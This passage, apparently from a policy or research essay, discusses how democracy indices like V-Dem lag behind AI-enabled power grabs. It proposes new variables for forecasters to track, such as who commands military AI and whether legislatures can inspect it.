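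V-Dem publishes its scores yearly, so an AI-enabled takeover could be complete before any score reflected it. Event records such as DEED could give earlier warning, but DEED would need updating first.

Researchers could start recording whose orders military AI must obey when those orders conflict with the law, how many independent companies supply it, whether the legislature can inspect it, and whether the executive controls the election authority's systems. Existing data on AI surveillance show what governments have bought but not who commands it. Forecasters should leave these new variables out of the main forecast until there are enough cases to test them. Until then, they can publish the ordinary estimate beside a scenario that states how much they assume AI changes the number of attempts and their success rate.
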